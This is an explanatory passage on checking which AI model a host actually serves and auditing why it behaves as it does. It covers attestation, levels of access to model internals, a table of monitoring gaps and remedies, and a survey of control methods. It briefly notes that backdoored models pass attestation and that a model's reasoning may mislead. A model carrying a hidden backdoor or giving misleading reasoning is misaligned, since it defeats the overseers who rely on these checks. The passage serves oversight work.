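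Attested hardware overcomes that objection. When a host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a processor described earlier, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and weights it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature using the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with a published one. If an independent evaluator recorded the same fingerprint while testing the model, the customer can link the reply to the safety report. The developer can keep the weights secret, because nobody can reconstruct them from a fingerprint.

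Attestation proves which model is running but not that it behaves well. A model with a planted backdoor would still have a valid fingerprint. Attestation also doesn't verify filters and search tools that run outside the sealed area.

To learn why a model acted, an auditor needs some access to its internals. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish four levels of access. At the first, the auditor has only inputs and outputs. The second adds limited internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of different words. The third lets her run any analysis she likes on the model without being able to copy it, and the fourth gives her full access. With access to activations she could, for example, suppress the part of the calculation that seems to represent price and see whether the assistant still recommends the €420 flight. The third level would probably be enough for most audits and would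 reduce the developer's fear of theft, though Tlaie and Farrell stress that remote access creates its own security risks.

| Gap | What would narrow it | Does it need the developer or host to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced changes | Fixed snapshots and notices of changes | Yes |
| Unannounced changes | Regular test prompts | No, but the monitor needs an open account |
| Served model may not be the tested one | Attested hardware and published fingerprints | Yes, both |
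| Hidden reasoning, filters and routing | Fuller records with each reply | Yes |
| Other customers' traffic | Logs pooled between customers | No, but users' rights apply |
| Untried inputs | More testing, ideally with access to internals | Only for the internals |
| The cause of a reply | Repeated runs with one change | No, but the monitor needs an open account |
| The cause of a reply | Access to activations or weights | Yes |
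| Misleading reasoning | Training that does not penalise the reasoning | Yes |
| Misleading reasoning | Checks of answers and actions against known facts | No |

Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that commercial technology existed for fifteen of them. But those fifteen are ready to use only if the company serving the model cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that served a model and wanted to deceive outsiders. A law could compel some cooperation, as the AI Office's inspection powers do in Europe, but a private monitor can't.

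The travel agency could avoid several of these gaps by downloading an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and running it on its own computers. It could then keep one version for as long as it liked, read the raw reasoning and log every filter and tool. The assistant might be less capable, though, and the agency would still not know how the model would respond to a question that no customer had asked.
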